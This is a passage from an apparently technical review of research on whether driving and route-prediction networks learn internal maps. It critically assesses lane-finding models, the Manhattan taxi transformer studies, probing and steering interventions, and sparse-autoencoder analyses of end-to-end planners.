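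This is good evidence that the network can apply what it learned to new junctions, but the new layouts were variations on the training layouts, with more or fewer lanes or connections. The direction error was lower on the new layouts than on the training layouts (0.319 against 1.059), so the new ones may have been easier in that respect.

Karlsson and Sjoberg also included training examples without lane markings. In the one comparison they show, the network produced equivalent lanes for the same intersection with and without markings, so it could apparently infer lanes from the shape of the road. Similarly, PilotNet's saliency maps highlighted parked cars where there were no lane lines.

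This network outputs lanes because its training targets were paths along lanes. The result shows that paths can replace lane labels. Karlsson and Sjoberg did not examine the network's hidden layers, so the result doesn't show that a network trained to predict camera frames would form lanes internally.

### Connecting the lanes into a graph

A planner also needs to know which lane leads to which. *Learning a Model for Inferring a Spatial Road Lane Network Graph* (Karlsson, Wong and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same two input layers and adds outputs for the points where lanes enter and leave the scene. It also replaces the squared error with an absolute error over all cells, plus a penalty 100,000 times as strong for missing a cell on the path. The network marks every cell as lane at first, and the absolute error then gradually removes the cells that no path crosses. On new layouts, this network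 found 99.93% of the true lane cells.

A conventional search algorithm, A*, then finds the connections. It uses the network's local scores to look for the best route from each entry to each exit, and it can step from one cell to the next only in roughly the direction the network predicted. Afterwards, the program merges the stretches that several routes share, which leaves at most three pieces per lane: one before the junction, one across it and one after it.

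The resulting graphs had no errors in 337 of 340 samples of the training layouts (99.1%) and 199 of 220 samples of 11 new ones (90.5%). Inconsistent directions in asymmetric layouts caused 14 of the 21 failures, and a forking lane caused the other seven. These layouts were also artificial.

*Learning to Predict Navigational Patterns from Partial Observations* (Karlsson, Carballo and colleagues, 2023) used the tracks of real vehicles in Boston as training paths. The resulting lane graphs overlapped with the true map slightly better than those of two systems trained on true lane maps (an IoU of 0.442 against 0.420 and 0.389). The comparison is loose because the papers on those two systems don't specify which streets were used for training and testing.

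This version includes a world model that fills in parts of the street the sensors have not yet covered. Without it, the IoU was only 0.223, so predicting unseen road helped a lot. But the input still included the road's location, as estimated by a pretrained segmentation network.

### Driven paths without a road mask

Other groups have left out the road mask. In *AutoGraph*, Zürn, Posner and Burgard (2023) trained a network to find lanes in aerial photographs, using about 880,000 vehicle tracks from six US cities, roughly 12,000 km in total. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on lane graphs drawn by people. When the task was to mark the lanes reachable from a given point, the network trained on vehicle tracks had an IoU of 0.233, and the one trained on human-drawn graphs had an IoU of 0.281.

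The gap is small, which suggests that recorded traffic provides most of the information that human annotations would have added, at least for this network. Nobody marked roads or lanes for the version that learned from tracks, but it relied indirectly on vehicle labels because a pretrained detector had found the vehicles.

Frelek, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *GHOST*, used 30 hours of dashcam video from YouTube. They reconstructed the camera's path from the video and marked the strip of ground that the car covered in the next five seconds. The network then had to predict this strip from a single frame. Leaving out a constant, the loss for each pixel is

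L = −(y − ε) ln p

where p is the predicted probability, y is 1 on the driven strip and 0 elsewhere, and ε is a small number. If cars drive over such a pixel in a share q of similar scenes, the average loss is −(q − ε) ln p. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 wherever q is greater than ε, and towards 0 elsewhere. In effect, the network learns to mark every place that drivers reach more than occasionally.

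Frelek and colleagues observe that the predicted strips often cover alternative routes as well as the one the driver took. This fits the calculation, but the same loss also gives only a small penalty for marking too much, so a strip that extends into a second lane could be excess marking rather than a predicted alternative route. The output also has no boundary between two lanes if drivers often use both. The network's encoder had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, so it did not have to learn what roads look like from paths alone.

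### Predicting the next turn in Manhattan

Training directly rewards these networks for the lanes they output, so none of them needs an internal map. A network trained only to predict the next turn is a better test of whether a map can form without being a training target.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained such networks on routes through Manhattan. They had the start and end points of real taxi rides but not the routes in between. One dataset uses the shortest route between the two points, another uses shortest routes with simulated traffic delays, and a third consists of random walks through the streets. Each route is a sequence of symbols that gives the starting intersection, the destination, and then a compass direction for each street segment along the way. The map has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 street segments.

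The networks were transformers trained from scratch to predict the next symbol. On the usual tests, nearly 100% of their predicted turns were valid, and a linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time, compared with 10% for an untrained network.

Predicting valid turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map, as Vafa and colleagues show with a simple game. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Many city intersections likewise allow the same turns, so a network can confuse two of them and still predict a valid turn.

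The paper therefore proposes stricter tests. One of them, compression, uses two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both routes. The random-walk network passed this test in only half of the sampled cases, and the other two networks did much worse.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm follows real streets for as long as it can and adds a street that doesn't exist only where a route requires one. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Isolated errors don't seem to explain this, because adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

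Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the networks' turns with other valid ones. When they replaced 10% of turns at random, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 8%. The random-walk network still produced 74% valid routes when they replaced three quarters of its turns at random, and 51% when they replaced the same share with the valid turns it had given the lowest probability. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

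### Injecting an intersection

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map inside the same random-walk network instead of inferring it from the routes. The network has 48 layers, each of which represents a symbol with 1,600 numbers.

The feature for each intersection is a direction, computed by averaging the network's representations from rides passing through it and subtracting the average over all intersections. At layer 18, matching a new representation to the closest intersection average identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time.

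They then tested whether the network relies on these directions. If a taxi is at intersection X, the edit

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

removes the direction for X and adds the one for another intersection, T. Both are one street away from the destination, but in different directions. After the edit at layer 11, the network chose the correct turn from T in 93% of 200 cases. It did so in none without the edit and in 8% with randomly chosen intersection features. This is strong evidence that later layers use the position to choose a turn.

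Knowing the valid turns at each intersection is still not the same as knowing where each street leads. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues used a minimal sequence with a start, a destination, a slot for the current position and one move:

1. They replaced the representations of the first three symbols with averages over many rides, so that no particular route remained.
2. They added the direction for one intersection to the position slot, in layers 1 to 18.
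3. They gave the network a move, such as north, and measured which intersection's feature grew most at that move as they increased the injected amount.

If the network has learned the street that runs north from this intersection, the feature for the intersection at the street's far end should increase the most. That feature ranked first for 76.6% of the 8,934 streets tested and in the top five for 93.3%. Random guessing among the 4,516 candidates would rank the correct one first about 0.02% of the time.

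A linear probe supports this result. It identified the intersection at the end of each valid street with 89.2% accuracy, even for starting intersections left out of its training and for turns that the ride didn't take. With shuffled targets, its accuracy was 0.03%. The injection test adds evidence that the network itself can compute the next intersection from an intersection and a move, without relying on a trained probe for that step.

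### Why the two studies disagree

The 2026 study overturns the conclusion that the random-walk network lacks an accurate street map, but confirms that the network navigates unreliably. The 2024 tests measure whole routes, so the network can fail them either because its map is wrong or because it loses track of its position on a correct map.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the model losing track of its position. The features for thousands of intersections share a few hundred dimensions, so they overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection's feature can become stronger and lead to an impossible turn. This happens mostly when the model has already made many moves and is still far from its destination. These situations make up 0.1% of cases on training routes and 5.4% on the routes used to draw the map, but they account for 57% of the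 departures from the street network.

The compression test is also strict. It samples 30 continuations and counts a failure if any move in them has a probability below 1%. If each continuation had 80 moves and each move had a 1 in 3,000 chance of falling below that limit, the network would pass only about 45% of the time over the 2,400 moves, although it is almost always right. In 94 failed cases that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network had correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from a few streets away to more than 60, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

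*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* had already changed the Manhattan test for a similar reason. It used pairs of points that didn't require longer planning than the training routes, so that errors would be more likely to reflect a faulty map.

Continually adding the correct position back into the network directly tests this explanation. It increased the share of routes that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%, but raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. A weak position signal therefore explains some of the failures, but perhaps not all.

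For the two networks trained on shortest routes, the newer study largely agrees with the older one. In this table, the compression scores come from Vafa and colleagues and the other measures from Beckmann and colleagues:

| Training routes | Compression score | Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | Street destinations read by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 12.7% | 23.5% |
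| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The middle column may understate what the shortest-route network encodes. In a separate comparison, a trained probe identified the network's position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the method based on averages. But the network's low score for street destinations comes from a trained probe, so its map does seem to be poor.

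The injection test can also miss streets. Two smaller random-walk networks scored 81.9% and 94.8% with the street probe, but the correct intersection reached the top five in only 39.7% and 17.5% of their injection tests. Beckmann and colleagues therefore treat success in the injection test as good evidence of a street map, but don't treat failure as evidence against one.

The kind of route seems to matter more than the amount of training. Counting repeats, the network trained with simulated traffic processed about 8.4 billion symbols, compared with 4.7 billion for the large random-walk network. Shortest routes rarely include side streets that lead away from the destination, while random walks cover every exit. Ordinary drivers also choose routes to reach a destination, so a network may learn less about street connections from recordings of their trips than the random-walk result suggests.

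The random-walk network groups intersections by which turns are valid there. For 91% of intersections, the feature is closer to the average for intersections with the same valid turns than to the average for any other group. If the network confuses two intersections in the same group, the turn it predicts is usually still valid, which helps explain why the next-turn test misses these mistakes. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller network and tested it during training, it learned the sets of valid turns well before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. This fits the earlier argument that learning to predict tends to produce categories defined by behaviour.

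The network's map covers only Manhattan, with a separate feature for each known intersection, so it can't recognise a street in another city. Deep Tracking's static memory was similarly limited to a single junction. The Manhattan routes are also already divided into streets, each with its own symbol. A network that learns from camera images would first have to detect where one street ends and the next begins.

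## Whether driving networks use what they encode about other vehicles

The injection tests showed that a network can rely on its internal map of Manhattan, but the simulated taxis in those tests encountered no other traffic. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines three networks that must respond to other vehicles. It tests whether their hidden layers contain information about where those vehicles will go, and whether each network's own plan depends on that information. All three networks receive each vehicle as a separate object and the road as a ready-made map, so the study can't show whether a network discovers vehicles or lanes on its own.

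### Three networks that start with ready-made objects

The networks learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second traffic recordings. One network, which has 1.4 million weights, learned by imitation. It receives the last five time steps (half a second) and outputs the car's next small movement. Training rewarded it for giving a high probability to the movement the recorded vehicle made.

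Another network, with 1.2 million weights, learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), with copies of itself driving the other vehicles (self-play). It is based on *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which trains such agents to stay on the road, avoid collisions and reach a target position. The network receives information about only the current time step.

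Both networks receive data on up to 127 other vehicles and the 200 nearest map points, with each point labelled as a lane, road line, road edge, crosswalk or similar. Neither network is trained to output forecasts of where other vehicles will go. If their layers contain such forecasts, it is probably because the forecasts help them drive.

The third network, *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), does predict other vehicles. It divides each vehicle's path into half-second pieces, matches each piece to a token from a fixed vocabulary, and learns to predict every vehicle's next token. It also learns how lanes connect by predicting which short piece of road follows another, but the map it learns from already contains these connections.

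The reinforcement-learning network drives much better than the imitation network. After training on 10,000 scenes, it reached its goal in 98.9% of unseen scenes and hit another vehicle in 2.3%. The imitation network, trained on 80,000 scenes, reached its goal in 58.7% and hit another vehicle in 7.3%.

### Reading where other vehicles will go

Jeon and colleagues laid an 8 × 8 grid over the 100 × 100 metres around the car, which gives 64 cells, each 12.5 metres wide. A linear probe had to name the cell that another vehicle would occupy one, two, three or four seconds later. They scored it with the F1 measure averaged over cells, so a cell that vehicles rarely enter counts as much as a busy one. They then trained the same kind of probe on the raw input and subtracted its score. This table shows the difference in percentage points:

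| Network | Training scenes | 1 s ahead | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Imitation | 1,000 | 4.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 0.6 | −0.8 |

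The imitation network's gain grows up to 10,000 scenes and then levels off. Most of the gain concerns the next second. SMART's gain is similar at one second but stays at that level up to four seconds, as one would expect from a network trained to predict other vehicles.

The reinforcement-learning network is an exception. Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, its collision rate fell from 6.0% to 2.3%, but its gain at four seconds disappeared. Better driving evidently doesn't require more readable information about where other vehicles will be in four seconds. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the network increasingly concentrates on the near future.

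The gain also depends on the manoeuvre. With the imitation network trained on 80,000 scenes, the probe was more accurate one second ahead than the raw-input probe by 11.5 points for vehicles going straight, 8.3 for turning vehicles and 5.2 for reversing ones. With 100 training scenes, the gain on turns was only 1.2 points. Straight driving and a mixed "uncategorized" group make up more than 80% of the recorded paths, and reversing less than 1%, so the network had far less opportunity to learn the harder manoeuvres.

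Part of the growth with scale may come from the probes, because Jeon and colleagues also trained those on more data. For forecasts one second ahead, the probes' training data grew from 235,000 examples at the smallest scale to 140 million at the largest, so the table doesn't isolate what the networks learned.

The absolute scores are a bigger problem. The imitation network's probe for other vehicles stayed below 10%, while a probe for the car's own future position exceeded 50%. The vehicle probe beat the raw-input probe by 7.0 points, so the raw-input probe must have scored below 3%. Random guessing would score about 1.6% if vehicles were spread evenly over the grid.

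This is surprisingly low. A vehicle at 25 km/h covers about 7 metres in a second, so its current position largely determines its next cell. A linear classifier can also identify the cell from two coordinates x by giving each cell with centre c the score c·x − ‖c‖²/2, which is highest for the centre nearest to x. The raw-input probe may not have finished learning, or it may have lacked the positions, since the paper lists goal coordinates for other vehicles as inputs where one would expect current ones, though this may be a slip. In either case, some of the networks' gain could come from making current positions easier to read rather than from forecasting.

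Jeon and colleagues also checked which vehicles the networks represent best. With more training data, the networks' advantage over the raw input shifted towards vehicles that would be close to the car one second later. Among these nearby vehicles, the advantage was not clearly larger for those approaching than for those moving away. The networks had apparently learned to neglect distant traffic, but not to pick out the most dangerous vehicle.

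### The last second before a collision

To see whether the networks anticipate a crash, Jeon and colleagues examined simulated drives that ended in one. For each grid cell, they compared w, the probability that the probe gave the cell shortly before the collision, with a, its average over whole drives, and plotted

(w − a) / a

If a cell averages 0.02 and rises to 0.05 before a collision, its value is 1.5.

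For the imitation network, the pattern was weak and diffuse four, three and two seconds before the collision. A clear peak near the car appeared only in the last second (ten time steps). The reinforcement-learning network showed much the same pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had fewer than the 100 cases the researchers required. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² needs about two seconds to stop, so one second of warning is usually too little to avoid a collision by braking alone.

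Jeon and colleagues conclude that both networks emphasise the relevant vehicle too late. They may be right, but the late peak could also arise without any forecasting. A second before impact, the other vehicle is usually within a cell or two of the car, so a probe that reads only current positions would also produce a peak there. Four seconds before impact, the vehicles involved may be scattered over the grid, so averaging over many crashes could blur the pattern even if the network had singled out the right vehicle each time. This would not apply if the probe reads where that vehicle will be at the moment of impact.

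The maps come only from drives that ended in a crash, so they leave out cases where the network detected a danger early and braked in time. Comparing these crashes with near misses would show whether an earlier signal is associated with avoiding the collision.

### Driving with the other vehicles removed

In another test, Jeon and colleagues removed a random share of the other vehicles from 10,000 unseen scenes. When they removed all of them, the imitation and reinforcement-learning networks left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals. Training on more scenes reduced these effects.

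The paper interprets this as spurious reliance on other vehicles. Removing a vehicle takes away an obstacle without changing the road or the goal, so a network that uses other vehicles only to avoid them should drive at least as well on an empty road. The paper suggests the cause may be the Waymo data, in which a car rarely drives alone. In one published example, the lone car collides after about four seconds and its decoded plan no longer leads to the goal. With traffic present, the same network also crashes, but it then plans a route back to the correct path.

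*Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study on Waymo data, found a similar sensitivity in three forecasting networks. Five people per scene marked every road agent that influenced the recorded car's driving, and they marked 13% of the agents on average. The researchers deleted all the others and measured the change in each network's error, defined as the average distance between the car's true path and the closest of six forecasts. The size of this change, averaged over all scenes, was 25% to 38% of the average original error, depending on the network. The error changed very little in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few.

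The error rose in some scenes and fell in others. For one network, it fell in 43% of scenes, and the average rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. Deleting the road agents marked as mattering changed the networks' error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of unmarked ones.

Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations that would also fit Jeon and colleagues' result. A network may have memorised coincidences, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. It may be unfamiliar with nearly empty scenes. Or it may infer the drivable area from other vehicles, even though it also receives a map. Roelofs and colleagues support this last explanation with forecasts that break the rules of the road once the other vehicles are gone.

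Traffic shows where the road goes, and several of the lane-finding networks described earlier learned from it, so calling this last kind of reliance spurious is a little harsh. It is still a fault in a network that has a map and should be able to drive without other vehicles around. The removal test can't distinguish this reliance from unfamiliarity with empty roads. Training the same networks with vehicles randomly missing would be a useful follow-up. When Roelofs and colleagues did this with stationary road agents, one network's sensitivity fell from 25.1% to 22.3%, a modest improvement, but they dropped each agent with a probability of only 10%.

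### Changing one vehicle's predicted path

Removing a vehicle deletes everything the network knows about it. To test the role of its predicted path, Jeon and colleagues changed the representation of one vehicle in an early layer:

g′_o = g_o + (α / |S|) Σ_s w_l^s

Here g_o is the 128-number vector representing vehicle o, and w_l^s is the probe's weight vector for the chosen cell l at future time s. |S| is the number of future times, and α sets the strength. All other vehicles keep their original representations. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and another probe reads the car's own planned positions from a later layer.

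Suppose each vehicle's representation has two numbers and there are two future times. If g_o = (1, 0), the weight vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 1), and α = 2, then the average weight vector is (0.5, 1) and the changed representation is (1, 0) + 2 × (0.5, 1) = (2, 2).

In one of the paper's examples, the car should drive straight while another vehicle drives parallel to it on the left. Beyond the first second, the decoded plan curves away from the correct path, and the probe also puts the other vehicle in the wrong cells. When the researchers add the weight vectors for the cells where the other vehicle really went, the decoded plan shifts back towards the straight path, although they did not change the representation of the car itself.

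They call this kind of test "recovery". In the other kind, "adaptiveness", they move another vehicle's predicted path so that it conflicts with the car's plan and check whether the plan adjusts. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as intended:

| Network | Adaptiveness | Recovery | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
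| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The networks have similar totals but differ by manoeuvre. The imitation network changed its route in 20 of 23 cases but sped up in only 4 of 15 cases, such as those where the researchers made the vehicle in front go faster. The reinforcement-learning network sped up in 11 of 16 cases and SMART in 13 of 18. The coarse grid may hide some responses, because a car that speeds up by 2 metres per second gains only 8 metres in four seconds, which is less than the width of a cell. It can exaggerate others, because a tiny change can move a plan near the edge of a cell into the next one.

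These results are fairly good evidence that the later layers take other vehicles into account when planning. It is less clear that the networks use predictions of where those vehicles will go. The probe's weight vectors probably reflect a vehicle's current position as well as its future one, so the change may have made the network treat the vehicle as if it were already somewhere else. The network could react to that using only the current positions of vehicles.

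The evidence that correcting a prediction improves the plan is weaker. There are only 34 recovery cases, and 8 successes out of 16 are compatible with a true success rate from about 25% to 75%. The researchers selected and labelled the scenes by hand, starting from 100 per network. They read the plan with a probe instead of letting the altered network drive, so the counts are not evidence that it would have avoided any collisions.

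Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* and tested it more strictly. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They added probe directions to make the network take a long route instead of a short one, and counted a success only if it solved the level by the long route. Across 200 levels, changes in the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random vectors of similar length. When the aim was to make the network push a box along a longer route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

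Random vectors thus worked more than a quarter of the time in one of these tests, which makes success rates of 61% to 64% hard to judge without the same comparison. Jeon and colleagues show the effect of random target cells in only a few examples. In some, the plan doesn't change, and in one it starts to zigzag. *Knocked Off Course* (2026), a later study of robot control networks, includes a random direction in every causal test, along with a positive control (a change that should have an effect if the test works).

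*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deleting a vehicle changed the path planned by camera-based planners. Deleting a relevant vehicle changed the path 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting an irrelevant one, though in single frames an irrelevant vehicle could matter just as much.

### Steering a forecast by speed and direction

Researchers can also judge an intervention by the network's output. Taş and Wagner (2024) did this in *Words in Motion* with Wayformer, RedMotion and HPTR, three networks that forecast the paths of road agents. Each network receives an agent's past movement, the map and the traffic lights, so here too the input is already segmented.

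Linear probes read simple classes of speed and direction from the hidden layers quite accurately. Speeds below 25 km/h count as low, those from 25 to 50 as moderate and those above 50 as high. A path that turns by more than 15 degrees counts as left or right. For RedMotion trained on Waymo data, the speed probe was right 94.5% of the time, while always answering "low" would be right about 62% of the time. This high accuracy is not surprising, because past speed is part of the input.

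The more interesting step is to turn the classes into directions for steering. Taş and Wagner collected representations of slow and fast agents, subtracted one from the other in pairs, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction V in these differences. They then added it to the representation H of every past time step:

H′ = H + τV

where τ sets the strength and a negative τ slows the agent down. They also made a refined version with a sparse autoencoder, by computing the differences in its code and translating the result back. The code that worked best had 128 numbers, no more than the representation itself.

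The forecast speed changed almost in proportion to τ. Within a range of ±50%, a straight line explained 96.9% of the variation with the plain direction and 98.4% with the refined one. With the refined direction, τ = −50 reduced the forecast speed by about 50%. This is strong evidence that the later layers use the direction, because the effect is specific, predictable in size and visible in the network's output. In one example, speeding up a vehicle before a right turn also changed its forecast route, but the new route still followed the lanes, so the network seems to combine the altered speed with the map.

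Taş and Wagner halved the speeds in the Waymo validation recordings by stretching the first half of each future path over the whole period. RedMotion, trained on normal traffic, then made an average error of 3.27 metres. The error fell to 1.17 metres with τ = −50, 1.69 with −30 and 1.81 with −70. The researchers had chosen the slowdown and knew which τ would compensate for it, so the test shows precise control but not that the network can adapt to slow traffic by itself. Shortening the forecasts afterwards might also have reduced the error.

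The speed direction doesn't work equally well at all speeds. When Taş and Wagner computed it from only moderate and high speeds, its effect was no longer close to proportional. The direction may mainly separate slow agents from faster ones.

The direction from pedestrian to vehicle is nearly the same as two others. It is 10.9 degrees from the direction from slow to fast and 11.5 degrees from the direction from braking to accelerating. Taş and Wagner expected this, since vehicles tend to move faster than pedestrians. The similarity fits the idea that prediction leads to categories defined by behaviour, but principal component analysis may also have found the same dominant direction in all three cases. Adding the "vehicle" direction therefore can't show whether the network uses the category or only the speed that goes with it.

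The turning direction has a similar problem. When Taş and Wagner added a strong "right" direction to a vehicle that was turning left, the network predicted that it would stand still, and adding "left" made it speed up in the forecast. They suggest that adding "right" cancelled the left turn and made the vehicle's past look stationary. Another possible explanation is that the turning direction also changes speed. The direction from left to right lies 122.6° from the direction from slow to fast, and cos 122.6° ≈ −0.54, so each step to the right is also about half a step towards slow. Subtracting the speed component from the turning direction and repeating the test would show which explanation is right.

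## Sparse features inside planners trained end to end

Jeon and colleagues tested networks that receive every vehicle as a ready-made object. End-to-end planners that start from camera images have to extract any information they use about traffic lights, lanes and other vehicles from those images. These planners learn from recorded human driving and often build on a pretrained image network, so their features are poor evidence of what a network learns from prediction alone. But the planners are a good way to test whether a network's internal features can explain a driving decision.

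### A planner with one camera

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues at Purdue University built a small planner and trained sparse autoencoders on it. The planner receives one image from the front camera, the car's movement over the past four seconds, and the intended route (straight, left or right). A frozen image encoder turns the image into 1,024 patch vectors. The route and past movement set the starting value of a single vector of 384 numbers, called the query, which four transformer blocks update with information from the patches. From the final query, the planner generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds. It estimates how far each one is from the path a human driver would take and picks the one with the lowest estimate.

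Information about the scene can reach the path only through the query, so the group trained one autoencoder on the query after each block. Each code has 384 entries, at most 24 of which are active at a time. The code is no longer than the query, so the autoencoder can't fully separate the features if the planner represents more than 384 of them.

The group then linked features from the last block that tended to be active in the same scenes, which produced four clusters. They assigned each scene to its most active cluster and labelled each cluster with the most common route among its scenes. These labels matched the intended route in 98.3% of scenes (99.8% for straight routes, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns).

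The planner receives the route as an input, which makes the result less impressive. The three class scores also imply that between 78% and 89% of the scenes had a straight route, so always answering "straight" would score in that range. Two of the clusters separate slow from fast driving on straight routes, but the planner also receives the car's speed. The clusters mainly confirm that the autoencoder can recover variables the planner was given.

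To measure how much the image matters, the group combined 9,000 images with all three routes and two movement histories, one standing still and one driving steadily at about 6 metres per second. They then split the variance of the features by source:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Route alone | 26.1% |
| Past movement alone | 24.0% |
| Route and past movement in combination | 16.9% |
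| Image in combination with route, past movement or both | 18.5% |

In a combined effect, the influence of one input depends on another. If a red light raises a feature by 2 when the route goes straight and by 0 when it turns right, the average rise of 1 counts towards the image alone, and the difference from that average counts towards the combination of image and route.

The image contributes to about a third of the variance. The exact shares depend on the inputs the group chose. Standing still and driving are very different histories, and some combinations of image and history would never occur on a road, such as steady driving towards a car one metre ahead. A small share of the variance can matter a lot, since a single feature could decide whether the car stops.

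### Editing traffic lights and stop signs

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the camera images while keeping the route and past movement fixed. A vision-language model proposed a suitable change for each scene, and an image generator carried it out. Of the 615 edits, 193 turned a green light red, 145 added a pedestrian and 46 added a stop sign.

In one example, changing the traffic light to red strongly altered a few features, and the planned path changed from driving on to a full stop. In another, adding a stop sign shortened the planned path. Only the image had changed, so the planner must have used the image in these scenes.

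The editing didn't always work as intended. One edit put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another image the new stop sign was clearly visible, but the path became only slightly shorter. The examples don't show how often the planner responds correctly. Irrelevant edits of similar size would have been a useful control, because some features may respond to the altered pixels rather than the sign.

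### Turning single features up

The group tested whether the features that respond to red lights also make the planner brake. They raised the value of one feature at a time, converted the code back into a query, and ran the rest of the planner.

The features that responded most to red lights, stop signs and pedestrians affected braking in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one explains only about 3% of the variation in the other. Most of these features evidently do not make the planner brake, at least not individually.

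Some features do have reliable effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 scenes where the group tried it. But this feature belongs to the cluster for fast driving on straight routes, which wouldn't suggest that it makes the car brake. The mismatch is worse for curvature. The group checked whether features that are more active on curved paths also make the path more curved, and the direction matched for only 40.3% of features. They attribute this to the numerical sensitivity of the curvature measure, but a feature's typical scenes are still an unreliable guide to what it does.

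The group also used the sparse features to correct the planner's ranking of its 50 paths, which reduced the average distance from the human driver's path by 3.44%. The same correction reduced that distance by 2.74% with the original query in place of the sparse features, and by 2.86% with an encoder that started from random weights and learned only this task. The planner's average error was 1.40 metres, so the sparse features reduced it by about 5 centimetres, at most 1 centimetre more than either control. All of these tests compared paths with recordings, and the altered planner was never tested while driving.

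### Finding faults in a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, used sparse autoencoders to look for faults in two existing planners, GTRS and iPad. Both planners score many candidate paths and choose the best. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the score, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area and obeying traffic lights. Calculating the correct scores for training requires a map and the positions of other vehicles, so the planner learns from much more than examples of human driving.

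The researchers placed the autoencoder just before the scoring step, where the planner has one vector for each candidate path. They considered it infeasible to name every feature, so they grouped features that are active in similar scenes and looked at the scenes that activate each group most. They also traced individual features back to the camera pixels and checked which features changed when they removed an input.

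One group of features responds to intersections and lane markings, one to following other traffic and one to straight roads. Several features respond to a car ahead, depending on its distance, type and colour. Another feature responds to yellow markings at left turns. In one scene, this feature was highly active although the planner chose to go straight, and it lowered the score of the chosen path. A feature can therefore respond to something in the scene without supporting the planner's decision.

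Tracing features back to pixels can't pinpoint a feature for weather or lighting, which has no particular location in the image. It can also be misleading, because the image network in GTRS tends to produce strong values at the centre of the image whatever the feature represents.

To find out which outputs a feature affects, Motzkus and Bernhard replaced the feature's value with its average and measured how much each score changed. They found a fault in GTRS, where a feature for a car close ahead affects the traffic-light score. Cars often queue at traffic lights, so the planner seems to have learned to treat a queue as a sign of a light. In iPad, removing the rear camera didn't change the features, so the planner apparently doesn't use that camera. Comparing the planned paths with and without the camera might have shown this without an autoencoder.

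The researchers then set three GTRS features to zero. The overall driving score, an extended version of the one used for DriveLaW, rose from 0.496 to 0.593 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original planner without an autoencoder scored 0.524. In effect, the car drove more cautiously. Its score for staying on the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875 and its score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, while its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

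Understanding the features probably did not lead to this improvement. Motzkus and Bernhard chose one of the three because it lowered several scores and the other two because they were closely correlated with it, but did not say what any of them represents. The car-ahead feature behind the traffic-light fault was not among them, and the traffic-light score hardly changed.

The driving score is also very sensitive to small disturbances. With no features removed, standard autoencoders of different sizes produced scores from 0.418 to 0.552, although each preserved at least 96% of the variance in the original vectors. A gain of 0.097 would be more convincing if removing three randomly chosen features had no such effect, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

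### Information that is missing and information that goes unused

A planner can fail because it never extracted the relevant information or because it didn't use the information it had. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these cases in six small models. Some driving systems plan with vision-language models, which encode an image and pass the result to a language model that answers questions about the image.

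The researchers generated sets of simulated street images that differ in only one respect, such as whether a pedestrian is present, how many there are or which way they are walking. They trained linear probes to read this difference from every layer, at distances from 5 to 50 metres. What they could read, and where, depended on the concept:

- **Presence:** At up to 20 metres, probes could detect a pedestrian almost perfectly from the middle-to-late layers of the image encoder onwards. Accuracy was lower at greater distances but partly recovered in the language model.
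- **Number:** Probes could partly read the count from the image encoder, and accuracy jumped in the middle layers of the language model.
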